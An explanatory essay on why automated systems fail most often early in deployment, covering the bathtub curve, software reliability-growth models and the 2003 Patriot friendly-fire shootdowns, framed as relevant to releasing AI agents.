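# Why failures of complex automated systems cluster early in deployment, and what this implies for releasing AI agents

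## What early failure means and how it is measured

Early failure is the tendency of a new system to fail more often in its first days or months of real use than it does later. Many engineers and operators take this for granted. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* repeats a military aviation adage that you should never fly the A-model, or first production version, of anything.

Whether failures cluster early affects how a system should be released. If a system fails often at first and then improves, the people releasing it can limit the number of users until it does. Limiting users mostly postpones the same failures if the system fails as often in its second year as in its first week, though a small first release can still reveal that the system is too poor to release at all.

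Engineers can limit the damage from early failures in several ways. In a staged rollout, an organisation releases a system to successively larger groups and decides before each expansion whether to continue. A canary release is a small first stage that engineers compare with the old version, so they can stop a bad release early. In shadow mode, a new system runs on real inputs, and its operators record its outputs without acting on them.

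### Counting failures against use

A failure is an occasion when a system does something wrong or harmful in real use. A defect is a flaw in the system that causes a failure only under certain operating conditions, which are the inputs, users, connected systems and surroundings that the system meets in use. A defect can have no effect for years and then cause thousands of failures in an afternoon because the input that triggers it has suddenly become common.

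Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, counted in hours, requests, flights or orders. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) dates the technical idea of reliability to the years just after the First World War, when engineers compared aeroplanes with one, two and four engines by their accidents per hour of flight. Backblaze, which stores customers' data on hard drives, counts exposure in drive days (one drive running for one day). Its annual failure rate for 2025 was 1.36%, or a little over one failure for every hundred drives running for a year.

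The number of failures and the failure rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose a firm releases a program that books appointments. Each user makes 20 requests a month, and users report every failure.

| Month | Users | Requests | Failures | Failures per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 200 | 0.5 |

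The firm's support desk handles five times as many complaints in the third month as in the first, even though each request is only a quarter as likely to fail. A manager who saw only the complaints would wrongly conclude that the program was getting worse. The manager needs both figures, because the total harm depends on the number of failures, while the failure rate is the better guide to whether the program is improving. If the firm had let in all 20,000 users at the start, and the first month's rate had lasted all month, users would have met 800 failures that month instead of 40.

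Dividing by exposure is harder when measuring how failure depends on age. Many submarine components have served for one year and far fewer have served for twenty, so a plain count will show more failures among young components even if age makes no difference. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* therefore divides the failures at each age by the number of components that were in service at that age. It compares this to studying newspaper obituaries. The listed ages suggest when people tend to die, but you also need a census to know how many people of each age were alive.

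### Three measures of a system's age

Whether a failure is "early" depends on the measure used. There are at least three: calendar time since release, accumulated exposure, and time since the last change of version or operating conditions.

Calendar time and exposure agree only when use is steady. *Reliability Management of Failure Rates* notes that people live one hour per hour, but many products run intermittently. A backup pump that has stood in a plant for five years may have run for only a week. Heavily used software, by contrast, can build up a lot of exposure in a few days. At 400,000 requests a month, the booking program would handle its first 20,000 in about a day and a half. If its failure rate falls because engineers find and repair defects, that work still takes days or weeks, and the program keeps failing at the early rate in the meantime.

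Time since the last change is the easiest of these measures to overlook, and a change can return an old system to its early period. If a payment program has run for ten years and its owner now connects it to a new bank, the program is mature by calendar time and by exposure. But the new bank's messages may trigger some defects for the first time, because ten years of the old messages never reached them.

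The same thing happens to machinery. Efficient Plant's *When Increasing the PM Period Improves Reliability* (2010) describes circuit breakers that tended to fail soon after refurbishment. Refurbishing them more often raised the failure rate, because the breakers then spent more of their lives in the period just after a refurbishment. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) warns more generally that scheduled overhauls can bring early failures back into equipment that had been running steadily.

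Analysts have to judge which changes should set the clock back to zero, and their choice affects the result. Allen's office analysed a desurger, a device that smooths out pressure surges and contains a rubber bladder. When the analysts restarted the clock at some unscheduled repairs and part replacements as well as at planned overhauls, the failure rate rose sharply at 133 months, the age at which bladders failed. When they restarted it only at planned overhauls, the desurger appeared to deteriorate slowly and evenly. Reliabilityweb also describes how the office checks whether an overhaul makes a component as good as new. The analysts leave the clock running through the overhaul and look for a sudden improvement at that point. For one air dehydrator, they found that past overhauls had achieved little.

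### The bathtub curve

The standard picture of failure and age comes from hardware, and it plots the failure rate of a population of units against their age. The curve is shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high and falls, stays flat for a long stretch, then rises as parts wear out. Engineers call the early part "infant mortality" because the curve originated in life insurance, whose mortality tables recorded many deaths in the first years of life. According to Asterisk's *Rust in Numbers*, engineers were learning to read survival curves from graphs of human deaths by the 1930s.

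Sources give two different explanations for the high early failure rate. *Failure Rate*, a page from the engineering body IEEE, attributes it to flaws in materials, manufacture and assembly. Some units leave the factory weak and fail soon, so the survivors are mostly sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 units are weak and have a 50% chance of failing in any month, while the other 900 have a 1% chance. In the first month, 5.9% of the units fail. In the second month, 3.6% of the survivors fail, and by the sixth month the figure is 1.2%. The rate falls because most of the weak units have already failed, not because any unit has improved.

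Aviation Week gives the other explanation: designers, builders and operators are still learning the system and correcting it as they go. This explanation concerns the age of the design rather than the age of the individual unit. A hard drive made yesterday is a new unit, but its model may have been in production for years, in which case its makers have probably fixed the worst mistakes. Discussions of the bathtub curve often fail to distinguish these two ages.

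Engineers commonly describe the parts of the curve with the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate at age t is (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1). The constant η sets the time scale and β sets the shape. The rate falls with age if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1 and rises if β is above 1. If β is 0.5, for example, a unit four months old has half the failure rate of a unit one month old.

### How well the curve fits real equipment

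The best-known evidence against the curve comes from the airlines, which had long overhauled parts at fixed ages on the theory that older parts fail more. In 1961 a joint task force of the US aviation regulator and the airlines concluded that reliability and the time between overhauls were not necessarily connected. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, engineers at United Airlines, developed the point in a report for the US Department of Defense, *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978). They found six patterns in how the failure rates of aircraft components changed with age, one of which was the bathtub curve. NASA compares United's figures, which it dates to 1968, with those from a 1973 Swedish study and a 1982 US Navy study. The percentages are shares of the equipment examined.

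| How the failure rate changes with age | United Airlines, 1968 | Swedish study, 1973 | US Navy, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High at first, then flat, then wear-out (the bathtub) | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Flat or slowly rising, then wear-out | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Rising gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Low when new, then a quick rise to a steady level | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Constant at all ages | 14% | 15% | 42% |
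| High at first, then flat or slowly rising | 68% | 66% | 29% |

So the full bathtub is rare, mainly because the rise at the end is usually missing from the aircraft data. The two patterns that start high together account for 72% of the equipment in the United study and 69% in the Swedish one. People sometimes misread the studies as evidence against early failure.

The Navy's total is only 32%, and Allen's later study of 52 types of submarine component found early failure in just 8%. Reliabilityweb's explanation is that the Navy tests and runs in its vessels thoroughly before they enter service. Allen's data begin after the trials that follow commissioning, so they exclude breakdowns during those trials. Allen also notes that most of the sample was mechanical, and that electrical devices are more prone to sudden failure early in life. The published figures do not separate the effect of testing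 from the effect of equipment type. The effect of testing applies well beyond ships, because any organisation that tests hard before release moves some early failures into a period when they are not counted as failures in use.

Only one of the 52 submarine components, an electromechanical device with many valves, followed the full bathtub curve. Its early failures were mostly electrical, while its late ones were mostly in the valves. This fits Zabawski's remark in *Failure probability curves* (2018) that the bathtub is several simpler curves added together. According to Reliability Analytics' *Bathtub Curve*, semiconductors have almost no way of wearing out in the short term, and it is doubtful that mostly electronic equipment reaches the curve's final rise at all. Hard drives do have moving parts, but Backblaze found dips, spikes and plateaus instead of a smooth U in the 13 years of continuous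 records behind *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* (2025).

Another objection is mathematical and concerns the early end of the curve. Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, argue that the failure rate of real products is unlikely to be falling at ages very close to zero. The Weibull formula with β below 1, for example, gives an infinite failure rate at age zero. If the objection is right, a high early failure rate must rise before it falls, so it peaks some time after the product is switched on. The paper's practical concern is burn-in, in which a manufacturer runs new units before sale to weed out the weak ones. If burn-in stops too soon, customers could receive units just as their failure rate peaks.

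### Why software needs a different explanation

Very little of this applies directly to software. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of reliability in US defence systems, observes that software does not wear out or suffer fatigue, and the same set of inputs produces the same result every time. Every copy of a given version also contains the same defects, so there is no weak minority of copies to weed out. If the booking program mishandles appointments on 29 February, it does so for every user who asks for one.

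That leaves the age of the design and how people change and use the program. The failure rate falls if engineers remove defects or if users learn to avoid them. It can also fall when nobody has fixed anything, because a failure requires a triggering input and different users supply different inputs. The National Research Council notes that the reliability of the same software is likely to differ with patterns of use. In the booking example, the drop from 2.0 to 0.5 failures per 1,000 requests might reflect good repair work. It might equally mean that the first thousand users were enthusiasts who tried every feature, while the next nineteen thousand only made simple bookings. To find out which, the firm would need data that isn't in the table, namely failure rates on the same kinds of request from month to month.

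Correcting a defect sometimes introduces a new one, so software under development often does not improve steadily. The National Research Council also cites work from 2000 in which Graves and colleagues predicted faults from a program's history of changes. In their model, large changes and recent changes contributed most to the likelihood of faults. A program that is updated every week always has recent changes, even years after its first release.

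## How software failure rates fall as defects are found and users learn

Repairs and users' learning both tend to reduce a program's failure rate fastest at the start. They have different consequences for a release because a repair helps everyone who uses the program afterwards, while a user's learning mostly helps that user.

### Why the worst defects go first

Each defect has a trigger rate r, the average number of times per hour of use that someone's input makes it cause a failure. If those inputs arrive at random at a steady average rate, the chance that the defect has caused no failure after T hours of use is e^(−rT). If engineers also remove each defect as soon as it first causes a failure, it adds r to the program's failure rate until then and nothing afterwards, so its expected contribution after T hours is r·e^(−rT). The program's expected failure rate is the sum of these terms over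 all its defects.

A hypothetical program has three defects. On average, the common one causes a failure once in 10 hours of use, the uncommon one once in 1,000 hours, and the rare one once in 100,000 hours. The table gives expected failures per 100,000 hours of use.

| Hours of use so far | Common defect | Uncommon defect | Rare defect | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 10,101 |
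| 10 | 3,679 | 99 | 1 | 3,779 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 90 | 1 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 37 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The total failure rate falls from about 0.101 to about 0.0009 failures per hour in the first 100 hours of use, a drop of more than 99%. The expected number of defects falls only from 3 to 1.9. Nearly all of the improvement comes from removing one defect. Over the next 900 hours, the failure rate falls by only about 60%.

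These figures are averages over many imaginary programs of the same kind. The failure rate of any one program would fall in steps. After 100 hours, there is a 90% chance that the uncommon defect is still present and the true rate is about 0.001 per hour, and a 10% chance that the defect is gone and the true rate is a hundredth of that. The engineers usually can't tell how far the rate has fallen. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, points out that even after a perfect repair, nobody knows the "size" of the removed defect, so nobody knows how much the program has improved.

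A hundred machines running at the same time would accumulate the 100 hours in one hour, but the calculation assumes that every machine gets each repair immediately. Until the machines were repaired, the common defect would keep causing about ten failures an hour across all of them.

### How unequal real defects are

The failure rate falls steeply at first only if some defects are triggered much more often than others. If all defects were triggered equally often, removing a third of them would cut the failure rate by only a third.

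In a 1984 study of large system software at IBM, Adams found that more than 60% of the defects would each cause a failure, on average, less than once in a thousand years of running. The systems were acceptably reliable despite containing many thousands of defects. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) write that Adams found that a small proportion of the latent defects caused most of the failures in use. Even very rare defects cause failures when a program has enough users. A defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of running would do so about twice a year across 10,000 machines.

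A count of defects is a poor guide to how a program will behave. Fenton and Ohlsson examined two releases of a major commercial system, divided into hundreds of modules. Almost all the defects that testers found before release were in modules that then had almost no failures in use. Fenton and Neil suggest that testers may simply have tested those modules more thoroughly and removed their defects, but they had no data on testing effort to check this. A high number of repaired defects could therefore be either a good or a bad sign.

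Trigger rates also vary widely in laboratory experiments. *Software reliability* describes an experiment that ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs. The times between failures were very nearly exponentially distributed, as the formula above assumes, and each correction divided the failure rate by roughly the same factor. Engineers at Siemens similarly observed in practice that the trigger rates of successive defects form a geometric sequence, in which each rate is a fixed fraction of the one before. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) builds on this observation. The three defects in the table form such a sequence, with an unusually small fraction of one hundredth.

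One explanation for the inequality is how programs branch. To reach a defect, an input often has to pass a series of decisions in the code, and the chances of passing them multiply. With ten decisions, about one input in a thousand gets through if the chance at each is one in two, but only one in ten billion if the chance is one in ten. Mullen argued that because of this multiplication, trigger rates should follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Mullen also showed that this distribution fitted Adams's IBM data better than the formula Adams had used.

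In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) tested whether failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, using a program of more than 10,000 lines that the European Space Agency used to compute antenna settings. They measured how often each block of code ran and how often each of 28 known defects caused wrong output. Both distributions were close to log-normal. The spread (σ) was about 2.2 for this program, compared with Mullen's estimates of 2.6 to 3.5 for seven IBM and Stratus operating systems. With a spread of 3, about two-thirds of defects have failure rates within a 400-fold range, and the rest fall outside it.

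The evidence from the antenna program is limited because its inputs came from a random generator instead of real users. The curve for how often blocks ran also fitted worst for the blocks that ran most and least often, and early failures come from defects in the blocks that run most often.

### A limit that needs no trigger rates

*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) shows how to calculate an upper limit on the average failure rate from only N, the number of defects at the start, and T, the exposure since then. The calculation doesn't require the trigger rates of undiscovered defects, which are unknown.

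After T hours, a defect with trigger rate r contributes r·e^(−rT) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is largest at an intermediate trigger rate, because a defect with a high rate has almost certainly caused a failure already, so engineers have removed it, while one with a very low rate is probably still there but hardly ever causes a failure. The slope of r·e^(−rT) with respect to r is (1 − rT)·e^(−rT), which is zero when r = 1/T. The most a single defect can contribute is therefore 1/(e·T), or about 0.37/T, so N defects together cannot contribute more than N/(e·T).

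If a program starts with 100 defects and users run it for 10,000 hours, its expected failure rate is then at most 0.0037 per hour, or one failure every 272 hours. The true rate may be much lower. For the program with three defects, the upper bound after 100 hours is 0.011 per hour, twelve times the expected rate in the table. The gap is this large because none of the three defects has a trigger rate close to 0.01 per hour, which would give the highest expected failure rate at that point.

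Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, set out four assumptions behind the result:

- Engineers detect and correct a defect the first time it causes a failure.
- Removing one defect does not change how often the others fail.
- The trigger rates stay constant, which requires users to keep supplying the same mix of inputs.
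- No two defects fail on the same input, so their rates add up.

The first assumption is the easiest to relax. If a defect causes d failures on average before it is fixed, the ceiling becomes N·d/(e·T). If a firm hears about only one failure in ten, the ceiling is ten times as high, and the firm would need ten times as much exposure to bring it down to the original level.

Estimating N is harder. Engineers can estimate it from the size of the program or from how much of the code the tests exercised, but Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that it is hard to be confident the estimate is close. If engineers find more defects than estimated, the calculated ceiling is wrong. The ceiling also applies only to the average failure rate. If every defect had the worst possible trigger rate, the actual failure rate would exceed N/(e·T) about half the time.

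Their 2003 paper gives a tighter ceiling that assumes a log-normal distribution. It replaces the e in the formula with σ√(2π). When σ is 3, this is about 7.5, which lowers the ceiling to a little over a third of its previous value.

Both ceilings are inversely proportional to exposure, so each halving of the failure rate can take as much further use as the program has already had. That is tolerable for ordinary software. Suppose a program has ten defects and its owner wants a 90% chance of running it for a year without a failure. By the formula, this could take up to 37 years of use with immediate repair, which a thousand machines could supply in about two weeks. But civil aviation requires flight-critical software to fail less than once in a billion hours, and by the same formula a program with a single defect could need 368 million hours of use to reach that rate. Littlewood calls the testing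 times for such targets "astronomically large". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

### When a repair adds a defect or a new version arrives

The smooth fall in the table assumes that repairs only remove defects, but Littlewood says that attempted repairs commonly introduce new ones. Suppose a repair after 100 hours adds a defect that causes a failure once in 100 hours. The expected failure rate jumps from 0.0009 to about 0.011 per hour, and takes roughly another 360 hours of use to return to 0.0009.

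Repairing a very rare defect can therefore cause more failures than it prevents. Removing the rare defect in the table prevents 0.00001 failures per hour. If the repair has even a 1% chance of adding a defect like the common one, it adds 0.001 failures per hour on average just after the change, a hundred times as many as it prevents.

Adams concluded from the IBM data that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a relatively small number of frequent defects, which users discovered early in the software's life. Once code had built up some hundreds of months of use, the typical user did better to install a fix only after the defect had caused trouble. This advice does not apply to security flaws, because an attacker can trigger a rare defect at will.

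A new version brings in a batch of defects with no exposure behind them, while the old defects in unchanged code keep the exposure they already have. Bishop and Bloomfield's reasoning applies to each group separately. Imagine a program with 1,000 old defects and a million hours of use, whose makers release a version with 20 new defects. After 1,000 hours on the new version, the ceiling on the old defects' share of the failure rate is about 0.0004 per hour. The ceiling on the new defects' share is about 0.0074, twenty times higher, even though there are only a fiftieth as many of them. This is why a mature program can have an early period all over again after an update. (The outages that bad updates cause belong to the discussion of staged rollout.)

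Even that calculation assumes that the old defects cause failures as rarely as before, but a new version or a new kind of user can make those failures more frequent. When Bishop and Bloomfield ran the antenna program on a different mix of inputs, some blocks of code ran about ten times as often, and others about a tenth as often. A defect in a block that ran ten times as often could cause failures about ten times as often, with no change to the code. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, by Bishop and Povyakalo, treats this as a standing problem for systems such as emergency shutdown equipment and offers a way to correct a reliability claim when the mix of situations in testing differs from the mix in real use.

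Conditions can also change without a new version. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) classified what triggered each failure that customers encountered in the two years after a large operating system's release. The mix of triggers changed over that time. The formula r·e^(−rT) treats each r as fixed, so it works best over short periods and with a stable group of users.

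### Failure rates that fall without repairs

Jalote and Murphy (2004), in *Reliability Growth in Software Products*, argue that a product's failure rate often improves even if nobody fixes any defects. Users learn which commands and situations cause failures and avoid them. They also discover after installing the product that they need a newer driver or a compatible version of another program, and the related failures stop once they install it.

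The model follows a single user from the month of purchase. The user's failure rate is the sum of a constant rate s and a transient rate that starts at a and shrinks each month to a fixed fraction q of its previous value. After k months, the failure rate is s + a·q^k.

Support staff do not usually record whether a caller is new to the product, so Jalote and Murphy could not observe individual users. They had monthly totals of sales and of failures that users reported to support. In any month, the people using a product are a mixture of those who bought it that month, the month before and so on. The model gives each group its own failure rate and adds up the failures. Jalote and Murphy searched for the values of s, a and q that brought the model's monthly totals closest to the reported ones, using data from before each product's first service pack (a set of repairs released together as a new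 version). Rates in the table are failures per user per month.

| Product | Transient rate at first, a | Steady rate, s | Fraction of the transient rate left each month, q | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.4 | under 10% |
| B | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 0.24 | about 16% |
| C | 0.177 | 0.067 | 0.10 | 26% or 29% |

A typical user of product A, a programming environment, would have 0.048 failures in the first month, 0.024 in the second and 0.014 in the third, with the monthly rate eventually falling to 0.008. Products B and C were more complex and needed more setup, and their transient failures declined faster. Jalote and Murphy think this is expected if much of the early trouble comes from setup, since a driver, for example, needs updating only once. However, they ranked the products' complexity informally, and the model's error, which the paper reports for product C, is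 largest where failures fall fastest.

They also published the monthly data for product A, scaled to protect confidentiality. The failures per unit below are each month's failures divided by all the units sold by then.

| Month after release | Failures reported | Units sold to date | Failures per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 367 | 4,618 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 853 | 19,003 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 791 | 30,797 | 0.026 |
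| 6 | 805 | 46,210 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 1,218 | 62,106 | 0.020 |
| 11 | 1,058 | 79,733 | 0.013 |

Monthly failures nearly tripled, from 367 to 1,058, while failures per unit fell by a factor of six, from about 0.079 to 0.013, much as in the booking example.

New buyers keep the overall failure rate above the steady one. By the model's estimates, people who bought product A in the eleventh month owned 9% of the units but had a third of that month's failures. Averaging over all use since release gives a higher rate still. By the eleventh month, that average was 0.020 failures per unit per month for product A, compared with 0.013 in that month alone and an estimated 0.008 for an experienced user. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes the same pattern for equipment in general. When early failures decline towards a constant rate, the cumulative average falls more slowly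 and stays too high for a long time.

### What the sales and support data cannot separate

The main evidence that patches did not cause the fall is an estimate that fewer than 1% of users downloaded them. The products came on CDs, and the makers could not change discs already in the shops. Users who had found a way round a problem also had little reason to download the patch. If the estimate is right, patches can't explain a sixfold fall. But Jalote and Murphy call the estimate informal, and they had no figures on who had installed which patches.

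Even without patches, the monthly totals don't show whether users stopped calling because they learned to avoid failures or because they fixed their setup. For example, a user might stop calling because they no longer run a command that crashes or because they installed a new driver.

The totals also count only reported failures, which are a fraction of all failures. Jalote and Murphy assume that this fraction stays fixed, and mention an earlier analysis that put it at 10%. It seems quite likely to fall, because someone who has already called support about a crash and learned a workaround will probably not call about the same crash next month. Reported failures would then drop faster than real ones, and the data would look the same as if users had learned to avoid the crash.

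Units sold are also a rough measure of exposure. Copies can sit with distributors for weeks or months before anyone installs them, which makes the early failure rate look lower than it was. Copies that people no longer use stay in the count, which makes the later rate look too low. People may also use a product more heavily in the month they buy it. A change in who is buying can lower the average by itself, an effect covered in the section on apparent clusters.

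The data hint that months of ownership don't fully explain failure rates. The model should do well in the first month after release, when every user was new. Its published values for product A give about 222 failures that month, but users reported 367, and rounding in the published values is too small to account for the gap. The first buyers may have been more adventurous than later ones, or other companies' drivers may not yet have been updated to work with the product. Either would mean that failures depend on the product's age as well as on how long each person has owned it.

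A maker with better records could largely settle the question by comparing the first months of newer and earlier users. If people who join in month six have as many failures in their first month as the original users did, the product has not improved and each user is learning separately. If they have far fewer, repairs, better instructions or better-prepared surroundings have probably reduced newcomers' failures. The two groups need to contain similar people doing similar work. Automatic updates make this comparison more useful than it was in 2004, because repairs now reach most users while they are still learning.

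How much of the fall comes from users learning affects what a firm can predict from a small first release. Suppose a firm gives a product like A to 1,000 people, waits until their fourth month, and then admits 20,000 more. The first group's failure rate has fallen to about 0.011 per user per month, so the firm might expect about 210 failures among the newcomers in their first month. If the fall came entirely from users learning, the newcomers will start at 0.048 and have about 960. In that case, the firm should have based its forecast on the first group's first month. It could also prevent some of those failures by building what the first group learned into the installer and the instructions.

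## How Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war

The formulas for falling failure rates assume that a system keeps receiving the same mix of inputs. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, failed after that mix changed. In the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, even though the Army had used the system since the early 1980s.

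### What Patriot does and what its crew decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar follows each moving object in its area and records its movement as a track. Patriot's software then uses the object's speed, location, flight path and electronic emissions to classify the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar signals). The battery also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the lack of an answer is one of the signs Patriot uses to identify a hostile missile.

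*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software picks out threats but fires at each one only if the crew orders it to. In automatic mode, the software fires at any track that meets set criteria unless the crew stops it.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has studied Patriot since the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). He argues that Safeguard's level of automation did not suit Patriot, which works in lower, more crowded airspace where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle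 each step of an engagement. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 automatic engagement was the default in the Army's guidance.

Patriot's main task in 2003 was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which have short ranges and threaten troops and bases. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. Batteries could still fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

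### The three incidents

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the display in a nearby battery showed such a missile coming straight at the battery's crew. The Tornado did not respond to the identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

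The Ministry of Defence lists many contributing causes. The software's criteria were much broader than the Iraqi threat required, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider airspace, and nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) points out that the battery therefore relied on a single means of identification, the encrypted IFF query, which failed.

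The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the track if they had waited for the Tornado's path to change. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The crew reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, found that they had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. Its investigators found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

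On 24 March, the radar of a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery. AP reported that the missile damaged the radar and caused no US casualties. The Defense Science Board counts this among Patriot's friendly-fire incidents, although here the pilot mistook a friendly system for an enemy one.

Patriot displays sometimes showed crews ballistic missiles that did not exist, according to a CBS report quoted in a 2004 article in the AI Incident Database. Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last email home, UPI (2003) reported. On 2 April, a Patriot missile shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to his carrier, killing him.

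The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes CENTCOM's findings, one of two accounts of how this happened. A battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also took the jet for a missile, one heading for the battery itself. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. They were probably too confident. Two batteries tracking the same jet with the same kind of radar and software could easily make the same mistake, so the second report was not independent confirmation.

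In Hawley's account, nobody deliberately ordered the launch. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before firing. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the engagement told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared its supposed target, its seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

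CENTCOM's summary does not explain how operators confused a jet with a much faster missile. The false track in Hawley's account would explain it, but he and CENTCOM disagree about whether the command centre meant to fire. In both accounts, people acted on a report of a ballistic missile when there was none.

### Shortfalls and exposure

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. The board attributed the friendly-fire incidents to a complex chain of failures. It said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

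The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it properly. Air defence units also lacked a shared picture of the sky. The communication links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships, and the means of matching their tracks, did not exist, although people tended to assume that these systems exchanged data and agreed on what they were tracking. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

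The board also criticized Patriot's operating methods, displays and software as a poor match for the war. Its protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust it, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles.

To see why the ratio matters, suppose the software recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile.

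| Setting | Friendly flights | Enemy missiles | Friendly flights classified as missiles | Share of "missiles" that are friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy missile attack | 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 41 | 82% |

The software is equally accurate in both settings. A crew that fires at everything the software labels a missile will almost always be right in the heavy attack, but will usually be firing at its own side in the second setting. Testing the software only against heavy attacks would overstate how far crews could trust its labels in Iraq.

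The board also explained how even an extremely rare error could cause failures. With about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, there were up to 2.5 million combinations of a battery and a friendly flight, so two shootdowns amount to fewer than one per million combinations. This rate is rough because no battery could detect every flight, and a flight could pass the same battery more than once. The chances of error were also not independent. For example, an aircraft with broken IFF equipment would fail to answer any battery it passed.

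Exposure on this scale is hard to reproduce in a test. If a shootdown occurs once in 20,000 ordinary flights, a test with 1,000 such flights has about a 5% chance of producing one. But testers can stage difficult situations, and the underlying problem had already appeared in Patriot's tests.

### Why crews trusted the software

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the human side of the incidents. Vane described operating Patriot as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email that reached Hawley.

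Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and training and operating procedures did not cover it. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. Automation had also changed the operators' job from controlling the system to supervising it. Nobody had paid much attention to which tasks this left them, or how to train them for those tasks.

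The 1991 war made matters worse because Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles convinced the Army that crews could rely on automatic mode. There were already reasons for caution. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, and a clock error had let one through at Dhahran. The Dhahran error is an example of a failure that comes late. After the war, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience.

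The remaining training did not prepare crews to question the system. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, report that the Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. The Army assessed crews on the same routines they practised, so they could be fully qualified without ever having dealt with a false missile track. The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

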